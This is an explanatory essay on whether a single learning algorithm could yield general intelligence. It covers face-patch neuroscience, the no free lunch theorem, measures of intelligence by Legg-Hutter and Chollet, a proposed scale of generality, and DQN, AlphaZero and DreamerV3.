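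For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) raised three macaques without letting them see faces. Staff wearing welders' masks raised them by hand, played with them several times a day and gave them colourful toys, so that faces were the main thing missing from what they saw. Four other macaques grew up normally. By the age of 200 days, the normal monkeys had clear face patches, but the deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent or no responses specific to faces. The deprived monkeys' patches for bodies and scenes were in the usual places, and their hand patches averaged 311 cubic millimetres, compared with 202 in the normal monkeys. When they looked freely at pictures, the normal monkeys looked more at faces and the deprived monkeys more at hands.

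Arcaro and colleagues explain this without assuming an inborn idea of a face. A newborn monkey's visual cortex already contains a map of the visual field. Infants learn that faces matter and look straight at them, so signals from faces keep arriving in the part of the map that serves central vision, and this repeated experience forms a face patch there.

A defender of inborn face areas can reply that the patches existed at birth and withered from disuse. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a 2024 review by the same team, reports that the deprived monkeys' face regions never reached normal strength, even after the monkeys began to see faces. Either withering or a critical period for learning could explain that. Arcaro and colleagues object that nobody has found face patches at birth, and that an inborn area that appears only after experience is almost impossible to distinguish from a learned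 one.

Studies of blind people seem to support the opposite conclusion. MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind* describes an MIT experiment in which 15 people blind since birth handled 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes in a scanner. Touching faces produced face-specific activity in the usual place, at levels similar to those in sighted people who touched the same objects. Arcaro and colleagues' explanation cannot account for this location, because the blind participants had never looked straight at anything. The area's pattern of connections with other regions did predict its location, and a model fitted to sighted people worked for blind people and vice versa. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, took this to suggest that connections present at birth guide where the area develops. *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral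 visual cortex*, by van den Hurk, Van Baelen and Op de Beeck, had already found, using natural sounds, that preferences for categories such as faces and scenes do not require visual experience.

But the blind participants had a lifetime of touching faces and hearing people, so the study shows only that they did not need to see faces. They may still have needed some other experience of them. Georgetown University's *Researchers Pinpoint Brain Area Where People Who Are Blind Recognize Faces* describes a sensory substitution study in which a device turned simple images into sounds, and blind people's face areas responded to the faces it encoded. The researchers concluded that the area depends on exposure to the geometry of faces, whichever sense provides it. This largely reconciles the findings from the blind participants and the monkeys, but not completely, because the monkeys could presumably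 feel their own faces.

Scans of babies haven't settled the dispute. *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* (2024) found a response to faces even in the youngest infants scanned. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* (2024) found no reliable response to faces at three to four months, in a test that compared faces with many other categories and showed them against a background. Even an early response could have been learned, because a two-month-old has already seen many faces.

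Artificial networks further complicate the argument for inborn areas. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every image containing a face from a network's training data. The network still developed units that responded more strongly to faces than to other objects, though less selectively than usual, and it could tell faces apart without a significant loss of accuracy. Nobody had built a face detector into the network, so a stronger response to faces in a brain that has seen few of them need not be inborn either.

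The most plausible account combines the two sides, with a flexible learning procedure working on connections that are partly laid out in advance. A recent study that fits this account, *Visual experience contributes to separation of face and language responses*, compared 20 adults blind from birth with 28 sighted people. Responses to faces and to language overlapped in the left hemisphere of the blind group but were separate in the sighted group. The paper suggests that the region has an inborn bias towards communication, and that seeing helps to separate its responses to faces and language.

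### Machinery outside the cortex

Even if the whole cortex learns in one way, the brain also relies on other structures. The striatum, which lies beneath the cortex, helps select actions and learn from rewards. Hawkins and colleagues leave it out of their theory, though they call the cortex's connections to it "undoubtedly important". Their theory also relies on the thalamus to convert directions relative to the moving sensor into directions relative to the object. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons and helps make movements accurate. So the evidence for a single learning procedure is much better for perception than for control.

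Some of this older machinery works without learning. *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain* (2026) describes newly hatched chicks that preferred a screen showing two hens moving towards each other to one showing them moving back to back. The paper attributes such preferences in chicks to structures below the cortex, and other researchers have attributed newborn babies' interest in faces to these structures too. A simple inborn preference like this could give the cortex the right examples to learn from.

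The linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist C. R. Gallistel reject general-purpose learning more thoroughly. Gallistel compares learning mechanisms to organs, each with a structure that suits its job. A desert ant wanders in search of food and then runs straight home, so it must add up its directions and distances as it goes. Honeybees that have flown only in the late afternoon can still signal on an overcast morning that the sun is on the opposite side of the sky. They have never seen the morning sun, so some knowledge of how the sun moves must be built in. Chomsky similarly argues that children could not learn grammar from the limited speech they hear unless much of its structure were inborn.

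Insects have no cortex, so ants and bees don't refute a hypothesis about the cortex. They do show how much an animal can gain from having the right assumptions built in. Language is a harder case for the hypothesis. Language models have learned fluent grammar without any grammar built in, so a general procedure can learn it. But they train on many thousands of times more words than a child hears, so their success doesn't answer Chomsky's point about limited data.

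### What follows for artificial systems

If the hypothesis is true, at least one physical system reaches general intelligence mainly through a single learning procedure. That would make the general route to AGI more likely than assembly from narrow parts. In the previous section's invented example, an even split between those routes raised the forecast of AGI within five years from 10% to about 22% when the general algorithm succeeded. If the neuroscience persuaded a forecaster to give the general route 90%, the forecast would rise to 29% instead. If it persuaded them to give that route only 20%, the forecast would rise to 15%. The dispute about the brain therefore affects the forecast, but no outcome of it would make AGI within five years more likely than not.

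Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't show that any particular artificial algorithm is the one the brain uses. Many algorithms can learn to see and hear, just as many found edges in Ng's comparison. Some researchers are trying to copy the cortex more closely. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) describes Monty, a system modelled on the theory of cortical columns. Monty recognises complex three-dimensional objects and works out their orientation. Transformers can do a much wider range of tasks, though they owe little to theories of the cortex.

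If the hypothesis is false, a general algorithm could still produce AGI, because machines don't have to learn as brains do. The brain's built-in machinery evolved without a designer, and training on enough data might produce a substitute for it. But that could take a very large amount of data, which could be especially slow to collect for control, where a robot may have to gather each example in real time. Success with faces and speech would also be weaker evidence about planning or reasoning, since those abilities might depend on machinery that perception never uses.

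## What would an algorithm have to do to count as general?

No algorithm can be general in the sense of learning every possible task well. Wolpert (1996) proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that if all possible problems count equally, every learning algorithm is on average equally accurate on cases it hasn't seen. This result is known as the "no free lunch" theorem.

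### A case with three photographs

Suppose each of three photographs either shows a woman called Anna or doesn't. A learner sees the correct answers for the first two and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sets of answers, and the table shows how three simple learners would do on each.

| Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Repeats the second answer | Guesses the opposite of the second | Always guesses yes |
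|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong | right |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right | wrong |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong | right |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right | wrong |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong | wrong |
| Total right | | | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

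A cleverer learner would do no better. Whatever the first two answers are, two rows match them, one with a yes for the third photograph and one with a no. Any guess is right in one of those rows and wrong in the other. The first two answers can form four pairs, so every learner is right in four of the eight rows. More photographs don't help, because among the rows that match the known answers, half have a yes for any given unseen photograph and half have a no.

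Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through a similar case, in which someone predicts on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty. There are 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule, however unreasonable, is right all three times in exactly one of the eight possible sequences of outcomes and wrong all three times in exactly one other.

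The theorem also applies to methods for choosing between algorithms. Scientists usually hold back some of their data and pick the algorithm that predicts it best. Wolpert points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that a scientist who picked the worst predictor would do just as well over all possible problems.

### Why learning works anyway

The 50% result depends on counting all eight rows equally. Suppose someone took the three photographs a second apart, so Anna is probably in all of them or in none. If those two rows have a 45% chance each and the other six share the remaining 10%, the learner that repeats the second answer is right 93% of the time, the one that guesses the opposite is right 7% of the time, and the one that always guesses yes is still right 50% of the time.

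The successful learner has an inductive bias that suits these photographs. An inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some explanations of its data over others. This learner assumes that things mostly stay the same from one second to the next. Without any assumptions, a learner would have no reason to prefer either answer for the third photograph.

An algorithm does well only if its bias fits the problems that people actually give it, so it isn't enough for some rows to be more likely than others. If Anna were playing a prank and stepped in or out of view between shots, guessing the opposite would do better. Wolpert says he does not think all problems are equally likely in reality, but he adds that showing they are not doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use.

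One algorithm can therefore be good at faces, speech, vision and movement only if these tasks share some regularity that a single bias can exploit. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the regularity real-world tasks share is simplicity. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. Random data almost never has a short program. The chance that a program can shorten a random string by 21 bits or more is at most about one in a million. Goldblum and colleagues found that the labels in the real datasets they examined were far more compressible than random labels.

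They also tested whether a bias designed for one kind of data would suit another. They arranged tables of figures, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, as images and trained vision networks on them. Neighbouring numbers in such a table aren't spatially related the way neighbouring points in a photograph are. The networks learned the tables anyway, and their solutions were simple enough to guarantee most of the accuracy they achieved. Language models also favoured simple number sequences, even before training.

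Wolpert replies that attempts to refute his theorem by appealing to simplicity just assume that some problems are more likely than others. He is right as a point of logic, but everyone who learns anything makes that assumption. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that treating all problems as equally likely is also a strong assumption, since it implies that training data is no evidence about anything outside it. The assumption that the world has simple regularities has a much better record.

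How much credit an algorithm deserves for its successes also depends on where the bias comes from. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that many standard learning algorithms need two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of candidate explanations that someone has chosen for the problem. The bias is then in the model, and the algorithm can be completely generic. In a neural network, much of the model is the architecture, so if the architecture was designed for one task, as DeepFace's was, the learning algorithm deserves less of the credit.

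### A score over every computable task

Since no algorithm can do well when all tasks count equally, a measure of generality has to count some tasks more than others. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, include every task that a computer could set, and give simpler tasks more weight. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
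| π | The agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action |
| μ | An environment: anything that answers actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess |
| E | All the environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(μ, π) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment |
| K(μ) | The Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, in bits |
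| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence, which is the weighted sum of its rewards |

As an invented example, suppose a coin-guessing game takes 5 bits to describe and chess takes 20. Their weights are then 1/32 and about one in a million. A chess computer that earns the full reward at chess and nothing at the coin game scores about 0.000001. A crude learner that earns 0.6 at the coin game and nothing at chess scores about 0.019, nearly 20,000 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps statistics on which actions have brought rewards.

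Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. The score is a sum of infinitely many terms, and each term depends on the length of the shortest program for an environment. Finding that length requires running every shorter program to see what it produces, but some of those programs never stop, and there is no general method for identifying which ones. Engineers can find short programs but can't in general prove that they are the shortest. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore describes the formula as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

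The formula has another problem that more computing power wouldn't solve. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and the formula doesn't specify one. If chess were a built-in command that took 2 bits, its weight would be 1/4 and the chess computer would easily beat the crude learner. A difference of ten bits changes a task's weight about a thousandfold, so even the small differences in program length that Legg and Hutter expected between reasonable languages could change the weights a lot.

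Legg later saw this as an unresolved part of the theory. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he said that human intelligence in a human-like environment is a natural reference point. That reference point fits the milestone better than the original formula does. Tasks involving faces, speech, vision and movement are all complicated, so success at them would add almost nothing to a universal score, though it might be informative about a machine that is supposed to do what people do.

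### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". He thinks a list of skills, however long, is the wrong thing to measure. His definition also takes account of what the system had built in, how much practice it got, and how different the test was from the practice. Suppose two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same accuracy at recognising faces, one from four million photographs and the other from four thousand. They are equally skilled, but the second is more intelligent by this definition.

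Chollet's reason is that developers can give a system skill without intelligence, either by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's team did, or by adding data. He describes a program that stores a huge number of situations, each with a good response, and handles any new situation by using the response stored for the most similar one. With enough examples, such a program could beat any video game without understanding anything beyond those examples. He thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were conceptually similar. His main example was OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top players. But it could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

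He distinguishes three levels of generalisation, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar task, such as new photographs of cats. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he thought that only people, and possibly some other animals, had achieved extreme generalisation.

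Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about built-in knowledge. Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, depends only on the rewards an agent earns, so an agent that started with an enormous table of solutions could score very well. In Chollet's view, the intelligence would belong to whoever made the table. His account is more useful for judging a learning algorithm because it separates what the algorithm contributes from what the engineers and the data contribute.

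It is hard to apply in practice, though, because someone has to determine how much experience a system has had, and that is difficult for a model trained on much of the internet. A task may look new to the testers even though the model has seen thousands like it. Chollet recommends using tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and he built his own test with that aim. It was the predecessor of the ARC-AGI tests on which the best models now score highly.

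Efficient learning is also not part of most definitions of AGI. A system that can do what people do counts as AGI by Morris and colleagues' main performance standard, however many examples it needed. Efficiency matters more for the forecast. Faces and recorded speech are plentiful, but there are few records of repairs to a rare machine. An algorithm that needs millions of examples may therefore fall well short of the full range of human work, even after it masters all four tasks in the milestone.

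### Are people general?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks it is a mistake to call even human intelligence "general". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a December 2025 exchange that began when he said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. His main example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he returns to the example and says that a $30 gadget can beat a person.

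LeCun has also proposed a thought experiment, which *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them in a baby and reconnected them through a device that shuffled their order, always in the same way. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is certain that the child would never see as well as other people. This is a harsher change than Sur's rewiring of ferrets, which did not shuffle the fibres.

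The shuffled eye illustrates inductive bias. LeCun argues that visual cortex depends on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points, as they do in every normal eye. The toy network that distinguished a face from a wall doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. If someone swapped its two inputs before training, it would learn the same rule with its two weights swapped. In this respect the toy network is more general than the visual cortex. But a large network built on the same plan would have to learn from data that neighbouring points are related, and it would need many more pictures to learn to see.

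Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he claimed that the brain's architecture, like that of today's large AI models, could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In response to the chess example, he said it was remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

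In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author doubt that brains can learn everything that is computable, even in theory. They add that such an ability would not matter in practice, because real brains have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that people feel general because they can't perceive the tasks that are beyond them.

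LeCun's side has the better argument on this point. "Given enough time and memory" removes the constraints that make intelligence difficult, much as the definition of AIXI does. But this has little effect on what would count as AGI, because AGI, as most people use the term, needs only the human range of tasks, whether or not that range deserves to be called general. LeCun and Manyika record LeCun's view that machines will undoubtedly match people in all domains at some point.

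Goldfeder and colleagues also claim that specialised systems will beat general ones. Given finite resources, they say, a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry will fold proteins less well than one that only folds proteins. Training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but it can also cause "negative transfer", in which the tasks compete for the same weights and performance on each declines. They also argue that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero.

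The argument about energy assumes that tasks have nothing in common, but Goldblum and colleagues' experiments are evidence that real tasks have a lot in common. The claim about proteins and laundry is more plausible, but AGI doesn't have to outperform every specialised system. A system could perform worse than specialised software at every task and still reach Morris and colleagues' threshold for Competent AGI.

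Yampolskiy suggests another way round the limit: putting many algorithms into one agent and letting it choose between them. Contrary to his view, the no free lunch theorem would still apply to such an agent, because a rule for choosing an algorithm is itself an algorithm, as Wolpert's example of the two scientists shows. The agent could nevertheless do very well on real problems if its rule suited them.

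Both sides of the 2025 dispute value the ability to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to adapt to outperform people at any task they can do and to learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They say their idea is closest to Chollet's definition, but they refuse to call it general and don't want human performance to be the standard.

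### Six degrees of generality

None of these accounts distinguishes the different things that tasks can share, so the scale below is original to this reference. Each step reduces the work people have to do for each task.

| Step | What the system does | What people still supply for each task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same architecture, retrained | Learns each task in a separate training run | Settings, data and a new run |
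| 2. Same settings too | Learns each task without manual adjustment | Data and a new run |
| 3. One set of weights | Does all the tasks without retraining | Data, during joint training |
| 4. Transfer between tasks | Does better at one task because it learned another | Data, but less of it or for a better result |
| 5. New tasks from little data | Learns a task that was not in its training from a few examples or a short practice | A few examples |
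| 6. Abilities chosen for a goal | Works out which abilities a goal needs and combines them | The goal |

Step 1 is based on Goldblum and colleagues' account of how neural networks replaced separate hand-designed methods for images and text, and how transformers then took over the work of several kinds of network. Step 2 applies Sterkenburg and Grünwald's question of what an algorithm needs besides data. The settings include the size of the network and how far each correction moves the weights. Goldblum and colleagues argue that software can choose many of these by testing the options on held-back data. A system therefore meets step 2 if it always chooses its settings by the same automatic procedure.

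Step 3 is based on data2vec, which didn't reach it because it had to start again for each skill. Networks that send different inputs through different parts of their weights are a borderline case. Goldfeder and colleagues cite them as evidence that even general systems specialise internally. Such a network reaches step 3 if it learned all its parts together and learned where to send each input, because then nobody had to divide up the work by hand.

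Step 4 comes from Goldfeder and colleagues' discussion of tasks that help or hinder each other. To test it, researchers train one copy of a network on speech alone and another on the same speech data plus images. If the second copy transcribes speech better, learning about images probably helped. If it does worse, the result is negative transfer, and the network has reached step 3 but not step 4.

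Step 5 combines Chollet's efficiency with Goldfeder and colleagues' speed of adaptation. Step 6 draws on Chollet's broad and extreme generalisation and on LeCun's account of planning, in which people use a mental model of the world to find a sequence of actions for a situation they have never faced. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun now considers the mark of intelligence to be solving new problems without prior training, rather than accumulated knowledge or skills.

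A system reaches a step only if it has also reached the ones below it. This rule excludes a product that meets a goal by passing work between separately trained models, because it fails step 3. Its success would not show what one algorithm can do. Such a product may still be very useful, and if AGI comes from combining separate systems, it may even be a better sign of AGI than a single algorithm would be. Goldfeder and colleagues would probably prefer it, since they regard the brain as a system of systems.

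The step an algorithm reaches also means little unless we know what the tasks were. The toy network reached step 2 with its picture and its sound, and that doesn't suggest artificial general intelligence is near.

The simplest version of the milestone, read literally, requires only step 1, because one algorithm could learn to recognise faces, follow speech, see and move in four separate runs. Goldblum and colleagues' results suggest that this was likely to happen whether or not AGI was near. If a network designed for photographs can learn from airline tables, success with both pictures and sound is not very surprising. In the earlier worked example, this favours raising the probability of reaching the milestone if AGI is not near from 0.15 to 0.3 or more, unless the forecaster requires a higher step.

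### The scale applied to the four tasks

The system also has to be good enough at every step. A reasonable standard is the performance of the median adult who has the skill. For recognizing faces and understanding everyday speech, that group includes nearly all adults.

The usual measure for faces is the share of pairs of photographs that a system correctly judges to show the same person or different people, as in DeepFace's test. For speech, it is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "the cat sat on the mat" and the system leaves out the second "the", the rate is one in six, or about 17%. For vision, the measure is often the share of new pictures in which the system names the main object correctly, and for movement, it is the share of attempts that succeed.

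These measures are enough for step 3, but steps 5 and 6 need different tests. In the table, the step 3 column assumes that the same weights do all four tasks.

| Task | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Matches photographs of people who were not in its training data. Measure: share of pairs judged correctly | Learns to tell individual sheep apart. Measure: labelled photographs needed to do as well as a person who studied the same ones | Gives a parcel to the right guest at a party. Measure: share of correct deliveries, including to guests whose faces it can't see |
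| Speech | Transcribes speakers who were not in its training data. Measure: word error rate | Learns to transcribe a language that was not in its training data. Measure: hours of transcribed speech needed to reach a set error rate | Writes the minutes of a noisy meeting. Measure: share of decisions recorded and credited to the right person |
| Vision | Names objects in photographs from a new source. Measure: share named correctly | Learns to spot an unfamiliar fault in a machine part. Measure: accuracy after ten examples, compared with a new employee's | Finds out why a kitchen floor is wet. Measure: share of staged leaks correctly explained |
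| Motion control | Picks up objects that were not in its training. Measure: share of successful attempts | Learns to use a new tool or a different gripper. Measure: minutes of practice needed to reach a set success rate | Makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Measure: share of kitchens in which it succeeds |

A step 3 result can easily be mistaken for step 5. A face recognition system may need only one photograph to recognise a new employee because it has already learned to compare faces. Chollet would call this local generalisation, since the employee is just another example. Telling sheep apart is closer to a new task, because the features that distinguish people may not distinguish sheep. How new it is depends on the training data, and a system already trained on thousands of labelled sheep should not get credit for learning quickly.

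Tests at step 6 have a different weakness, because their instructions can give away the answer. If the testers tell a robot to look at the guests' faces, compare them with a photograph and walk to the best match, they have already chosen which abilities it should use. They should give it only the goal, such as finding a particular guest, and vary the conditions so that no single ability is always enough. If a guest is wearing a mask and the robot stops when it could have asked her name, it can match faces but hasn't worked out what the goal requires.

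Wozniak's coffee test is the best-known example of step 6 for movement. Chollet classes it as broad generalisation, because the developers can't foresee every kitchen. A robot has to find the machine, recognise the coffee, work out unfamiliar controls and handle a cup without breaking it. One success would be weak evidence, since the kitchen might resemble those in the training data. Testers would need to use many kitchens and keep them secret until the test.

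Outsiders can run the tests for steps 5 and 6 on a finished product if they know enough about its training to choose new tasks. To confirm step 3, they also need the developer to disclose how the system works.

Even a long list of secret tests will miss something. In his interview with Patel, Legg proposes following a broad set of tests with a deliberate search for failures, in which testers look for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the machine can't. Once they could no longer find one, he would conclude that AGI had probably arrived. The same search would work for a single task at step 6. After a robot had made coffee in fifty kitchens, the testers would choose the fifty-first to try to make it fail.

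## What did one algorithm that learned many games show?

Video games test perception and control together, because a player has to interpret a moving picture and keep choosing actions. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a DeepMind program that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. DQN received only the pixels on the screen, the changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and a list of possible actions. It had to learn everything else, including what each action did, by playing.

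### How DQN learned

The network's input was the last four frames, converted to grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It had one output for each possible action, of which there were between 4 and 18 depending on the game. Each output estimated that action's value, which is the total reward to expect if the program took the action now and played as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards counted for slightly less, by a factor of 0.99 per step in the 2015 version. At first the program chose every action at random, to explore. After a million frames it chose one action in ten at random and otherwise took the one with the highest estimate.

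Nobody could tell the network the true value of an action, so the algorithm made its own target for each estimate from what happened next:

target = reward + 0.99 × the highest estimate for the next screen

If the game ended, the target was the reward alone. The algorithm then adjusted the weights to move the estimate towards the target, much as the toy network's correction rule moved its output towards the correct answer.

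Suppose winning a point in a bat-and-ball game takes three screens, each with one sensible action. The point is worth 1, all estimates start at 0, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target.

| | Ball far away | Ball approaching | Ball at the bat |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one point | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After two points | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After three points | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| After very many points | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

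The first point changes only the estimate for the last screen. With each further point, some of the value spreads to earlier screens, until the program prefers good moves while the ball is still far away.

Earlier researchers had found that combining a rule like this with a neural network could make the estimates diverge rather than settle. DQN's main remedy was experience replay. After every action, the program stored the screen, the action, the reward and the next screen in a memory that held the most recent million records. For each update, it drew 32 records at random. Successive screens are almost identical, so learning from them in order would repeatedly push the weights in the same direction. A program that favours moving left will also gather data mostly about moving left, which can keep it stuck with a poor strategy. Random draws reduce both problems and let the program learn from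 each record many times. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that DQN's performance deteriorated severely without replay.

As another safeguard, the 2015 version calculated its targets with an older copy of the network, which it replaced only at intervals. The same weights produce the estimates for every screen, so raising the estimate for one screen tends to raise the estimate for the next, and a target calculated with the current network would rise as well.

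### Forty-nine games and 49 networks

Mnih and colleagues first tested DQN on seven games. They compared its average score with the score an expert human player reached after about two hours on each game. The last column below uses a measure from their later work that sets random play at 0% and the human score at 100%.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert | DQN relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
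| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN beat the human on three games and all earlier methods on six. According to Mnih and colleagues, the three games where it was furthest behind the human require strategies that extend over a long time. They used the same architecture, algorithm and settings for every game, except for one setting in Space Invaders. The program normally chose an action on every fourth frame, but this made the game's blinking lasers invisible, so they changed it to every third.

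*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, extended the test to 49 games in 2015. Legg, whose 2011 milestone also involved games, was a co-author. The program, DQN, now combined each frame with the one before it, which dealt with flicker in every game and let the team use the same settings for all of them. DQN outperformed the best earlier learning methods on 43 games. On 29 it did more than 75% as well as a professional games tester, which was the team's threshold for human-level play. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball behind the bricks, where it destroyed many of them.

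The tester practiced each game for about two hours, whereas DQN played each for about 38 days, roughly 450 times as long. By Chollet's standard of efficient learning, DQN did badly even on the games it won.

The researchers chose DQN's settings through an informal search on five of the games and kept them for the other 44. The learning algorithm and architecture were general, but the researchers trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well.

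This generality came partly from choices that people made once for all the games. The network's layout assumed that neighbouring pixels are related, which is true of every Atari screen. Scores vary enormously between games, so the team counted every gain during training as 1 and every loss as −1. This let the same settings work for every game, but the program could not distinguish large rewards from small ones.

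DQN's best-known failure was Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player explores a dangerous temple and goes a long time between rewards. DQN's score there was about 0% of the human one. Random actions almost never reach the game's first reward, and until the program gets one, every target is zero and no value can spread, as in the bat-and-ball table. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, got substantially better results on this game and a similar one by starting the program from positions that human players had reached, which replaced the missing exploration with human help.

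### Go without human games

DeepMind's next famous program, AlphaGo, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It learned partly from the games of human experts, and it used one network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions. Yudkowsky (2017) notes in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games or hand-made features and needed only one network. After three days of playing against itself it was superhuman, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo yet.

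AlphaGo Zero began by playing almost at random. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, using the network to pick promising moves and judge the resulting positions. The search usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion, so the algorithm trained the network to predict the move the search selected and the eventual winner. The improved network then made later searches stronger.

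Two months later, DeepMind's AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go. After a day of training it beat Stockfish, a leading chess program that people had refined for years. The win is limited evidence that AlphaZero was more efficient, because it ran on more powerful hardware. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, gjm, estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power, and that on equal hardware Stockfish might have improved by about as much as AlphaZero's margin of victory. The estimate was rough, and Stockfish's developers later added a neural network to it. But even if gjm was right, AlphaZero had matched decades of specialised work without using any of it.

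AlphaZero still needed people to supply the exact rules of each game. The rules specified which moves were legal, what position each move would lead to and who had won, so AlphaZero could search ahead without error and play millions of games against itself. Another commenter, Zvi, listed other features that make Go suitable for this method: both players can see the whole position, nothing depends on chance, and the only goal is to win. He wondered whether the method would work for poker, where a program trained only against itself might be easy to exploit. A robot in a kitchen has none of these advantages. Nobody can write down the exact rules of a kitchen, and letting a robot learn from millions of attempts would be impractical because it would break things.

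### DreamerV3 and its imagined practice

One way round the need for exact rules is for the program to learn a model of its environment. DreamerV3 does this. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe it as three networks that learn together:

- The world model compresses each image into a short code, then predicts the next code, the reward and whether the game will continue, given the program's actions.
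- The critic estimates the total future reward from each situation.
- The actor chooses the actions.

The world model generates sequences of about 15 steps, which the paper calls imagined, and the actor and critic practise on them. DreamerV3 still has to act in the real environment to gather data for the world model, but the imagined sequences give it much more practice than its real experience alone would.

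It also has a better solution than DQN's to the problem of differing rewards. It converts large numbers to a compressed scale with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

so a reward of 1 becomes about 0.7 and a reward of 1,000 becomes about 6.9. The larger reward still counts for more, but not by enough to disrupt learning. Several other techniques serve the same purpose of letting one group of settings work when images, rewards and actions are very different.

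Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari games, three-dimensional mazes, and simulated robots that it controlled from either images or joint readings. These tasks were more varied than DQN's, since moving a simulated leg requires continuous forces instead of a choice between 18 actions. DreamerV3 generally did better than methods that experts had designed or tuned for each group.

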